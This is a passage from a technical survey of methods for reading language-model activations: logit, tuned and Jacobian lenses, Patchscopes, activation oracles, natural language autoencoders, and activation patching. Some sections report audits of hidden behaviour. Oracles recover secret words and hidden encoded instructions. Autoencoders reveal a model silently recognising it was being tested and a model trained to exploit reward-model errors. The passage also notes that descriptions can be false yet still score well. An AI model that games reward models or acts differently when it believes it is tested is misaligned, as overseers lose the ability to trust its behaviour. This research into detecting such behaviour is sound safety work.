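Belrose and colleagues initialised each correction to the identity and trained it for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final one. The target is the model's own output, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts the model hasn't learned.

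The correction matters a great deal in some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was so biased toward some words that its average prediction differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The average predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, which differ greatly in size, are only 0.0068 bits apart. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top word was often the input token at more than half the layers. The tuned lens was much less biased, and it predicted text better in models of up to 20 billion parameters.

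The tuned lens is trained to predict the output, so it can use correlations. Suppose a message is a single number *m*, and a later layer adds a number *c* from another position. In ordinary text *c* is usually about 2*m*, because both depend on the topic. The final value is *m* + *c*, so a map fitted to final values multiplies *m* by 3. But if someone changes only the message, *c* stays the same and the final value changes by the same amount as *m*. Reading the message through the fitted map therefore attributes to it information that the later layer gets from elsewhere.

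### The average effect on later words

The Jacobian lens measures the effect of changing the message. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the derivative of the final stream vector at position *t′* with respect to the vector after layer ℓ at position *t*. This derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian, whose entries give the rate at which each coordinate of the final vector changes with each coordinate of the earlier one. They average it:

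$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The average covers every source position, every position from there to the end of the text, and 1,000 prompts similar to pretraining data, giving one matrix per layer. Setting this matrix to the identity gives the logit lens. In the example with "cat" and "dog", where the later layers only rotate, $J_\ell$ equals $A_\ell$ and the lens agrees with the tuned lens. In the example with *m* and *c*, the Jacobian is 1.

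Averaging over prompts is meant to separate an activation's general effect on what the model is likely to say from its effect in one particular prompt. Suppose a small step along a direction for France raises the score of "France" by 1 in each of ten prompts. In each prompt it also raises the score of a different word by 3, such as "Paris" in a prompt about capitals or "euro" in one about money. The average effect is 1 for "France" and only 0.3 for each of the other words. Averaging over later positions accounts for words that the model might say eventually but not next.

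*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why such an average can approximate the best linear readout. If activations were normally distributed and the output depended on nothing else, the average derivative would equal the slope of a least-squares fit. Differences between the two come from nonlinear layers, activations that aren't normally distributed, and information the receiver gets from elsewhere.

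Gurnee and colleagues found that when a model computes something without stating it, the tuned lens tends to show the upcoming output, while the Jacobian lens can show the intermediate step. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the copied word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens's top words were "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, the top words were the rest of "crookedly". When the model wasn't told to think about a concept, that concept almost never appeared in the lens.

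A model can also use information that is missing from the lens's list of words. When the model had to continue a passage set in the past, its prediction matched the tense, but "past" was not among the top words. It did appear there when the same passage followed a question about when it was set. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can report only some of what it represents.

Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study uncertainty, reads every model at two-thirds of its depth. Even where the lens works well, it accounts for only a small part of the message. When Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations by combining up to about 25 of the lens's word directions, they typically accounted for no more than 10% of the variance. They argue that this part has a special role in what the model can report,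 and they tested this claim by changing that part.

Each direction is also limited to one token. In the vocabulary of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, "bicycle" is a single token after a space, but without the space it splits into "b" and "icycle". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the lens to concepts that take several tokens. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) represent a concept by a set of related tokens instead of its name alone. They also noticed that the same uninformative tokens ranked highest for many different images, so they subtract the average activation over a collection of ordinary photographs before applying the lens.

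### The failure on GPT-2

An independent test on GPT-2 small compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the word that the model itself would predict next. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. In the early layers, its median rank for that word was in the thousands, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43. In GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens was clearly worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other, with a rank of 221 against 220 for the logit lens. It was also worse at predicting words up to five positions later, a task that should have suited it better.

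This failure is only limited evidence against the lens tested here. Belrose and colleagues had already noted that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, which leaves little for a correction to fix. The estimate was also sensitive to the first few positions of a text, where activations can be extremely large. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the typical early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400, although the lens still did worse. Fitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 changed almost nothing. The test also scored only words that the model or the text produced, whereas the main claim for the lens is about concepts that never appear in the output. The poor results on later words are still evidence against using the lens on small, old models.

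Another objection is that a lens's output partly reflects which tokens are common. In GPT-2, the last normalisation adds a constant whose effect on a token's score has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. A lens can therefore rank many right answers highly just by favouring commas and other common tokens. Removing the constant made both lenses do far worse at the first layer, but the logit lens still did better than the other. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust absolute scores, but it doesn't explain the difference between the lenses.

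Larger models have given better results. Anthropic asked an outside researcher for a public review, and the reviewer's team reproduced several findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. The reviewer notes that in the paper's comparisons, a version limited to the immediate next word did only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured gain comes from including later positions. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

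That advice fits a test on Qwen2.5-7B, where the task was to detect when the model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used only word statistics from the transcript scored 0.690, and the difference was smaller than the margin set in advance.

### A second prompt as a reader

A list of tokens can't express a relation such as "the user seems to be a beginner", which takes a sentence. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the language model itself to put activations into words. The method runs the model on a source prompt and stores one activation. It then runs the model on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's activation at some layer with the stored one, and lets the model continue. The second prompt determines the kind of answer. A prompt that repeats various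 words, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; ?", encourages the model to name what the activation represents, while "Tell me facts about X" encourages a description.

The logit lens is a special case of Patchscopes in which the activation goes straight to the last layer. From layer 10 upwards, Patchscopes with the word-repetition prompt predicted the model's next word better than the logit lens and a simple version of the tuned lens, in four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. Without any training data, it also extracted facts and attributes significantly better than trained probes in six of twelve tasks, and about as well in five others. When applied to the last word of "Alexander the Great", it produced descriptions of Great Britain at early layers, then of the Great Depression, and finally of Alexander.

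This flexibility makes the source of an answer uncertain. Suppose we insert an activation for France into "The capital of X is" and the model writes "Paris". The activation may have held the capital, or only the country, in which case the layers after the insertion supplied the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that these layers can add information. However, the inserted activation is the only information the model receives from the source prompt.

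### Readers trained to answer questions

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder for each activation and a question, such as whether the text is positive. After the second layer, the method adds each activation $v_i$ to the vector $h_i$ at its placeholder:

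$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The added vector always has the same length as the one already there, so the oracle receives the message's direction but not its original length.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions given to the model, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions made from seven classification tasks. The rest were exercises in predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. These exercises need no labels, so they can be made from any text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

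The most informative tests used models with secrets. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. From activations on prompts that didn't contain the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, models had learned to follow hidden instructions in an encoded part of the prompt. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind.

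Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that their answers can also be vague, and proposes training on better conversations, using activations from several layers and inserting them more strongly. The order of the options in a question can alone affect the answer, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then reverses the two options and averages the results.

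### Descriptions scored by reconstruction

Supervised training needs examples where someone already knows what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement with two models. A verbaliser receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*. A reconstructor receives only the description and produces an estimate of the activation. Both train to reduce the error

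$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h),$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}.$$

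If always guessing the average activation $\bar h$ gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

Starting from plain copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source text. This gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. A penalty kept the verbaliser from drifting too far from ordinary language.

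The descriptions were useful in audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

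They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them mentioned being tested. More than 5% of transcripts qualified on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The measure is only relative, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

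The same descriptions contained many false statements about the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, judges accepted 64% of claims about a text's theme, 28% of claims about particular people or things, and 24% of claims about details. A description of a passage on Korean history, for instance, named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

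### Why a false description can score well

The training objective rewards a false description as much as a true one if both identify the activation equally well. Suppose the verbaliser writes "a text about dogs" for every text about cats and "a text about cats" for every text about dogs, and the reconstructor has learned the same swap. The reconstructed activations are exactly as good as before. More generally, the verbaliser can apply any one-to-one recoding of descriptions and the reconstructor can undo it, with no change in the error. Lewis's signalling games also allow such recodings. Only the initial training and the penalty for drifting favour the ordinary meanings of the words.

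Šekrst and Geld's central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an early example from the researcher Chalnev, who studied a similar system. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the system's two parts worked together, and simple probes classified the same activations better.

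Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions of activations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor doesn't depend much on exact wording. But consistently false descriptions would also pass this test, because these changes preserve their meaning. If a description wrongly said "a text about dogs", its French translation would make the same false claim.

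An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B shows that the problem is more than theoretical. The researchers behind *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained one autoencoder in the normal way and another from summaries that Claude had written to be false. They then had a language model judge each claim against the text:

| Initial summaries | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims before reinforcement | Plausible claims at the end |
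|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, even though one made hardly any plausible claims. Reinforcement did remove material that was merely useless. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial summary, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps.

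This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which covers the last word, reached 0.67. False claims may also be related to the text in regular ways that the reconstructor can learn. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and its normal autoencoder was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. Even so, the result means that a good reconstruction score can't be treated as evidence that a description is true.

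Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to improve accuracy directly. Their verbaliser for Qwen3-8B receives activations from 28 layers and a weighted average of activations from earlier positions. In the last 50 training steps, a language model also rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. This made claims substantially more accurate, but it made the verbaliser somewhat less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

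They also found that results on all their evaluations improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, descriptions became less informative about how the model solved mathematics problems and about when a book was written, even as reconstruction continued to improve. A description has limited space, and details that help an auditor may do little to help rebuild the vector.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

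Even a true description may come from the reader. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions that earlier studies had used, such as which currency a country has or which sport an athlete plays. They compared readers that received activations with an ordinary copy of the same model that received only the text and the question. The average accuracies over six kinds of question were:

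| Reader and its input | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reader, activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, activation of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model, text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Access to the activations gave no overall advantage. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and gave the reconstructed text to the ordinary model. The ordinary model did at least as well as the trained reader on four of the six kinds of question, and worse on the two about athletes. A reader could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, though these questions can't show whether it does. In a controlled test where the reader had knowledge that the model whose activations it read lacked, the reader's answers often reflected its own knowledge.

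The secret-word experiments are the best reply. The word isn't in the text, and the oracle is a copy of the original model, which never learned the secret. If the oracle names the word more often than chance, the information must have come from the activation. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide similar evidence in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of models with secret words, and descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of the models.

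Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave an oracle activations from prompts that contained only a person's name. Accuracy on questions such as the person's favourite food rose from about 5% for an untrained oracle to about 14% in the open models, and reached 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5. The models answered over 80% of such questions correctly, so the oracle failed to recover most of the facts they had learned. Some of those facts may not yet be in the activations when the model has processed only a name. The oracle still gives an answer in such cases, with no visible sign that it is wrong.

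For autoencoders, Bazzani and Mossing chose three properties that Qwen3-8B is poor at reporting, which were the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They gave the model either the text or a few descriptions of activations from it, and asked the question in 32 ways. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for nearly every wording. The descriptions therefore gave Qwen more usable information, in Xu and colleagues' sense, than the text did. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, could infer the properties well from the text alone, though less so for age. So the verbaliser may have recovered clues from the text and drawn a conclusion that Qwen's ordinary training doesn't encourage it to state.

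Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an autoencoder is less prone to such guessing than an oracle, because nobody asks it a leading question. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian can produce a plausible "yes" from the question alone. The researchers trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question changed scores by as much as 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass an electronic lock, made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

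Their own audit shows how hard it can be to tell whether a description's content came from the message or from the model reading it. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of these errors. Descriptions of its activations sometimes mentioned the study, and agents that used the descriptions could find the cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the same model, so the study was already in its weights, and the name may have come from there rather than from the activations. An auditor can still use the description to find out what the model has learned, but someone interpreting the message needs to know where the name came from.

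One result suggests that the verbaliser's output depended on the activation. Autoencoders trained on a later layer of the same model produced text about particular errors, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but not about reward models. If the verbaliser's own knowledge were enough to produce the references to reward models, they should have appeared at that layer too.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes judging each claim in a description separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. It explicitly doesn't require the claim to describe what the model does with the activation next. A description that passed would therefore show that the activation encodes the information, but the receiver might not use it.

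## Do the readings in words agree with the effects of changing the message?

Researchers can decode an activation into words, then change the same activation and see what the model does. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a viewer for this purpose, in which a user can read any vector in the residual stream with two lenses and then edit it. The two results need not agree, because each method passes the activation to a different reader:

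| Method | Reader it assumes | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A classifier trained on labelled examples | Can such a classifier recover a chosen property? | Whether the model uses the property |
| Logit lens | The unembedding alone | What would the model predict if it skipped its later layers? | Content that later layers still have to transform |
| Tuned lens | A map trained to match the final output | Which output does the activation predict? | Intermediate steps that differ from the output |
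| Jacobian lens | The later layers' average response to small changes | Which words does the activation make more likely, across many texts? | Concepts without a one-token name, and effects specific to one text |
| Patchscopes | The model, running on a second prompt | What does the model write when it receives the activation there? | Whether the answer came from the activation or the reader |
| Oracle or verbaliser | A model trained to describe activations | Which description does the trained reader give? | The same, and whether the model uses the content |
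| Activation patching | The model's own later layers | How does the output change if another activation takes this one's place? | What the activation is about, and content that backups also supply |

Only patching uses the real receiver, and it doesn't produce a description. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) calls lenses observational decoders, which cannot establish causal mechanisms by themselves. The Jacobian lens is a partial exception because it measures causal effects. However, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* treats it as a first-order approximation, which is reliable only for small changes.

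### Readable without an effect, and the reverse

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of disagreement in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts up to ten shapes without error. The network uses one token for each patch of the image and an extra token, called CLS, from which a classifier computes the answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to recover the count from single tokens, and patched the activations of the same kinds of token between images with different counts.

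In the final layers, probes recovered the count from a shape's token more than 90% of the time, but patching these tokens didn't change the answer. The classifier reads only the CLS token, so a count stored elsewhere can affect the answer only if a later attention layer moves it to CLS.

The middle layers showed the reverse. One image contained a square and a rectangle, and another contained only the same square in the same place. Copying the square's activation from the first image into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, but probes recovered the count poorly from such tokens. The tokens may hold only a rough count, since when the first image had three shapes and the second had one, copying the shared shape's activation raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. A rough count could move the answer in the right direction without letting a linear probe recover the exact number.

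In the middle layers, probes recovered the count from CLS with over 90% accuracy, but patching CLS there had no effect, perhaps because later attention layers were still writing to it. Patching it had an effect only in later layers.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar gap in two-layer models that process nested brackets. Probes could recover how deeply a bracket was nested, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect. Blocking the one attention connection that supplied the most recent open bracket ruined performance.

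### Swapping two concepts

In these studies, the probe read one property of the activation, while the patch replaced the whole activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes a closer comparison, because Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens's directions for single words both to read activations and to change them.

To exchange two concepts, they put the two word directions into a matrix *V* and computed

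$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of *V*. The two entries of *c* are the multiples of the directions that together best approximate *h*, and σ exchanges them. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the result contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Everything outside the plane of the two directions stays the same.

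One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction at every position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. The lens's definition guarantees only that the "ant" direction tends to make the model output "ant", not that later layers will use it to retrieve the number of legs an ant has.

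Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap made the predicted answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "ant" direction might have included a little of "6", which would explain the result without any intermediate step. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model was evidently using the concept before it had computed the answer.

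They also built a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and subtracting the average over all concepts. They then approximated this vector with up to 25 lens directions. The approximation explained only about 10–15% of the vector's variance. On 90 prompts, swapping the different parts gave these results:

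| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 60% |
| The lens-readable part of the concept vector | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

Most of the effect therefore came from a small part of the representation. The last row suggests that the rest of the vector works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept in readable form. However, holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept, which competes with the new one, so 6% may underestimate the effect of the rest of the vector.

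A harder test applied one swap to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the answers about a capital, a language and a continent to the ones for China. Across 16 such kinds of question, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were most common when the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens, so a strong reading did predict an effective intervention for the concepts tested.

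Some failures may occur because no single token matches the model's concept. Huang and Wang found support for this in vision-language models, where swaps generally had stronger effects when they used larger sets of related words for each concept.

### The same reading in different tasks

Gurnee and colleagues also found readable content that affected some tasks but not others. They gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, and the lens showed the name of each passage's language about equally often in four tasks. They then swapped that name for another language's in the activations across the question. When asked which language a Spanish passage was in, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

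In another experiment, the model used information that was missing from the lens. It had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. It broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing every lens coordinate for a number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties left the line breaks unchanged. When asked for the length of a line in the same text, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. The same replacement then changed the answer to "65". During the first task, the model must have had the count in a form that the lens couldn't decode.

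### Removing the readable part

To find out what depends on the lens-readable part in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for any of the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't just delete the answer. When they removed directions over the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from near perfect to almost zero. Most predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

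Across 14 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all of its performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, judging sentiment and grammar, and extracting answers from a passage. It fell well below an unmodified Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher, and answering trivia questions. On math problems, it lost much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately.

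Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model needs the readable part for flexible reasoning but not for routine processing. A simpler explanation, that the researchers removed words the model needed a little later, would fit many of these results. The lens's directions are the ones that make words more likely, and the researchers spared only words that were likely to come next. The tasks the model could still do mostly involve choosing from given options or copying from the text, while the others require it to produce new words. The mathematics result counts against this explanation, because writing out the steps also requires new words. Both explanations could be partly right.

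### Equal readings with unequal effects

A larger change in the lens reading need not mean a larger change in behaviour, even where the lens-readable content has an effect. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tested this on Qwen3.6-27B. Each prompt had a passage, a table that assigned symbols to four languages, and a question asking for the symbol of the passage's language. Mazaheri patched in activations from a second prompt that had a different table and a passage in a different language. If a patch transferred only the language, the model should look up that language in the first prompt's table and give a symbol that the second prompt didn't contain.

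Mazaheri compared the effects of replacing the whole stream, the attention layer's output, or one head's output at layer 39. All three patches moved the new language up the Jacobian lens's ranking by similar amounts, between 1.63 and 1.83 powers of ten. But replacing the whole stream increased the model's preference for the predicted symbol by 2.56, while the other two patches increased it by 0.44 and 0.35. In 80 pairs of prompts, the model switched to the predicted symbol 29 times when the whole stream was replaced, once when the attention output was, and never when the head's output was.

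The readings look similar partly because the scale is logarithmic, since 1.63 and 1.83 powers of ten are factors of about 43 and 68. That difference is still far too small to explain why one patch had more than seven times the effect of another. Mazaheri concludes that the lens isn't a calibrated measure of use.

The readable direction did matter, however. When Mazaheri transferred the whole stream but removed the lens direction for the new language, the model gave the predicted symbol 19–46% less often, depending on the layer and the choice of prompt pairs. Removing an equally large component along a random direction made no difference, and removing the directions of other languages made none on average. At least half of the effect remained without the new language's direction, so the stream must also carry the language, or something that indicates it, in a form that this direction doesn't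 capture.

### Scoring readings by the edits they allow

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to compare methods by a common standard. If a method assigns a feature to an activation, increasing that feature should produce the corresponding change in the text. They tested the logit lens, the tuned lens, probes and sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers or language models label those directions afterwards.

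For the lenses, the benchmark converts an activation *x* into word scores *z*, raises the score of the chosen word and converts the result back:

$$z = xD, \qquad z_i' = \alpha \max(z), \qquad x' = z'D^{+}.$$

Here *D* is the unembedding matrix, with the tuned lens's correction if there is one, and α sets the strength of the edit. The benchmark used 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", and ten topics, such as yoga and coffee. An edit counted as successful if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens. Another language model rated the text's coherence, and its ratings correlated strongly with people's.

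The lenses generally did better than the other methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. At edit strengths that kept coherence close to normal, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. Probes needed much larger edits, although every probe had classified its test examples perfectly. Asking the model to mention the topic worked better than any edit. None of the methods worked consistently on harder targets such as religious language, and the logit lens couldn't be used to make the model write French, because no small set of tokens stands for a language.

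This task favours the lenses. The stream is a sum, so adding the output direction for "yoga" raises the score of "yoga" whether or not the original message was related to yoga. A successful edit shows that a direction can control the output, but it doesn't confirm the reading of an unmodified activation. The edits also had little in common even when both methods succeeded on the same topic, since the autoencoders' directions were nearly perpendicular to the lenses'.

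According to Bhalla and colleagues, AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering models, gave similar results. Barez and colleagues, however, describe the logit and tuned lenses as largely useless for intervention, and count this as an advantage of the Jacobian lens over them. The 2024 results contradict their description of the logit and tuned lenses, at least for simple topics. As for the Jacobian lens, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, concludes that it is more useful for reading than for intervening. That test had only 25 prompts, and removing a lens direction made the answer worse in three of them.

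Tests from 2026 measure more directly whether a reading identifies what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* split a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing equally large sets that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. Most of the features with the largest weights in the probe were not ones the model relied on.

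*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) used networks where the correct effect of an intervention is known. One network predicts the output of a process with hidden states, so the researchers could calculate how a change in its belief about the state should change its predictions. Ordinary least-squares probes recovered the beliefs almost perfectly, but moving activations along the probes' directions had no effect on the output. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave a visibly distorted reading with more than ten times the error, but moving activations along its directions mostly changed the output as predicted.

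A reading that recovers a variable more accurately can be a worse guide to how changing the message affects the receiver. Suppose a message has the form (*z* + noise, 0.01*z*), and the receiver uses only the first coordinate. Least squares recovers *z* exactly by multiplying the second coordinate by 100, so changing the message along its direction has no effect on the receiver. With a suitable penalty, ridge regression avoids such a large weight and relies on the noisy first coordinate, which the receiver does use.

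Reading and intervention sometimes agree well. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the ordinary logit lens strongly predicts where steering will work.

### Is there a correct reading?

Two lenses can give different words for the same activation. Ma and Wolfinger (2026) point out in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* that existing lenses have no ground truth, so researchers can compare them only indirectly. The tuned lens depends on its training data, and Patchscopes depends on the second prompt and the layer where the activation is inserted. On "The capital of France is", Patchscopes gave "Paris" from the 6th of 32 layers in the model Phi-2, while the logit lens gave it only from about the 24th. If nothing inside the model gives a reason to prefer one of these choices, an intermediate activation may have no single correct reading.

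Ma and Wolfinger think the model's own geometry can supply one. A network with piecewise-linear neurons divides the space of activations into regions, and within each region it computes a linear function. If a token can't receive anything from other positions, the rest of the network turns its activation into a definite prediction, which they take as the activation's meaning. Their geometric lens computes it by forcing every head in the remaining layers to attend only to its own position,

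$$A_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and then running those layers as usual. It needs no training, prompt or collection of texts. For models with smooth neurons, the division into regions is only approximate.

A test of the geometric lens used prompts that first describe an imaginary world in which two cities, such as Marseille and Lyon, have exchanged names, and then have the model complete a sentence about where the Louvre is. The models usually answered with one of the two irrelevant cities. In Phi-2, the geometric lens's top word at layer 20 was the right city for 56% of prompts about Paris, 31% about London and 49% about Berlin. Patchscopes scored 55%, 25% and 13%, and the logit lens scored 5%, 15% and 0%.

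This test assumes that the true city is the correct reading, which is the point in dispute. From layer 20 onwards, the lens also stops the model from attending to the misleading cities, which alone could make it answer correctly. The lens may therefore produce "Paris" because the misleading cities no longer interfere, rather than because the model had already worked out the answer. Changing the activation could help decide between these explanations, but Ma and Wolfinger haven't yet tested interventions.

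The geometric lens may be the wrong procedure even though it is unique. In GPT-2 small, the inhibition heads' message affects where the name movers attend. Under the lens, every head attends to its own position whatever the message contains, so this effect disappears. The lens also leaves out what later positions would take from the activation. Although its reader is made from the model's own weights, it is a substitute for the parts of the model that normally read the activation.

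The model's behaviour does rule out some readings. Suppose the sender multiplies every message by an invertible matrix *M*, and the receiver first multiplies what it gets by $M^{-1}$. The model behaves exactly as before, so an account of what the receiver gets from the message should stay the same. The logit lens now applies the unembedding to *Mh* instead of *h*, and will usually give different words. The Jacobian lens passes, because its matrix becomes $JM^{-1}$ and

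$$(JM^{-1})(Mh) = Jh .$$

The geometric lens passes too, so this requirement narrows the choice without settling it.

If meaning is relative to a receiver, several readings can be correct for different purposes, but not all readings are equally good. When a lens reading conflicts with the real receiver's response, the response settles what that receiver uses. "Spanish" correctly described what the model used to name the passage's language, but not what it used to continue the passage. Whether a message encodes something is a separate question from whether the receiver uses it. Huang and Chang's probes correctly showed that the final shape tokens encode the count, although the classifier never uses it.

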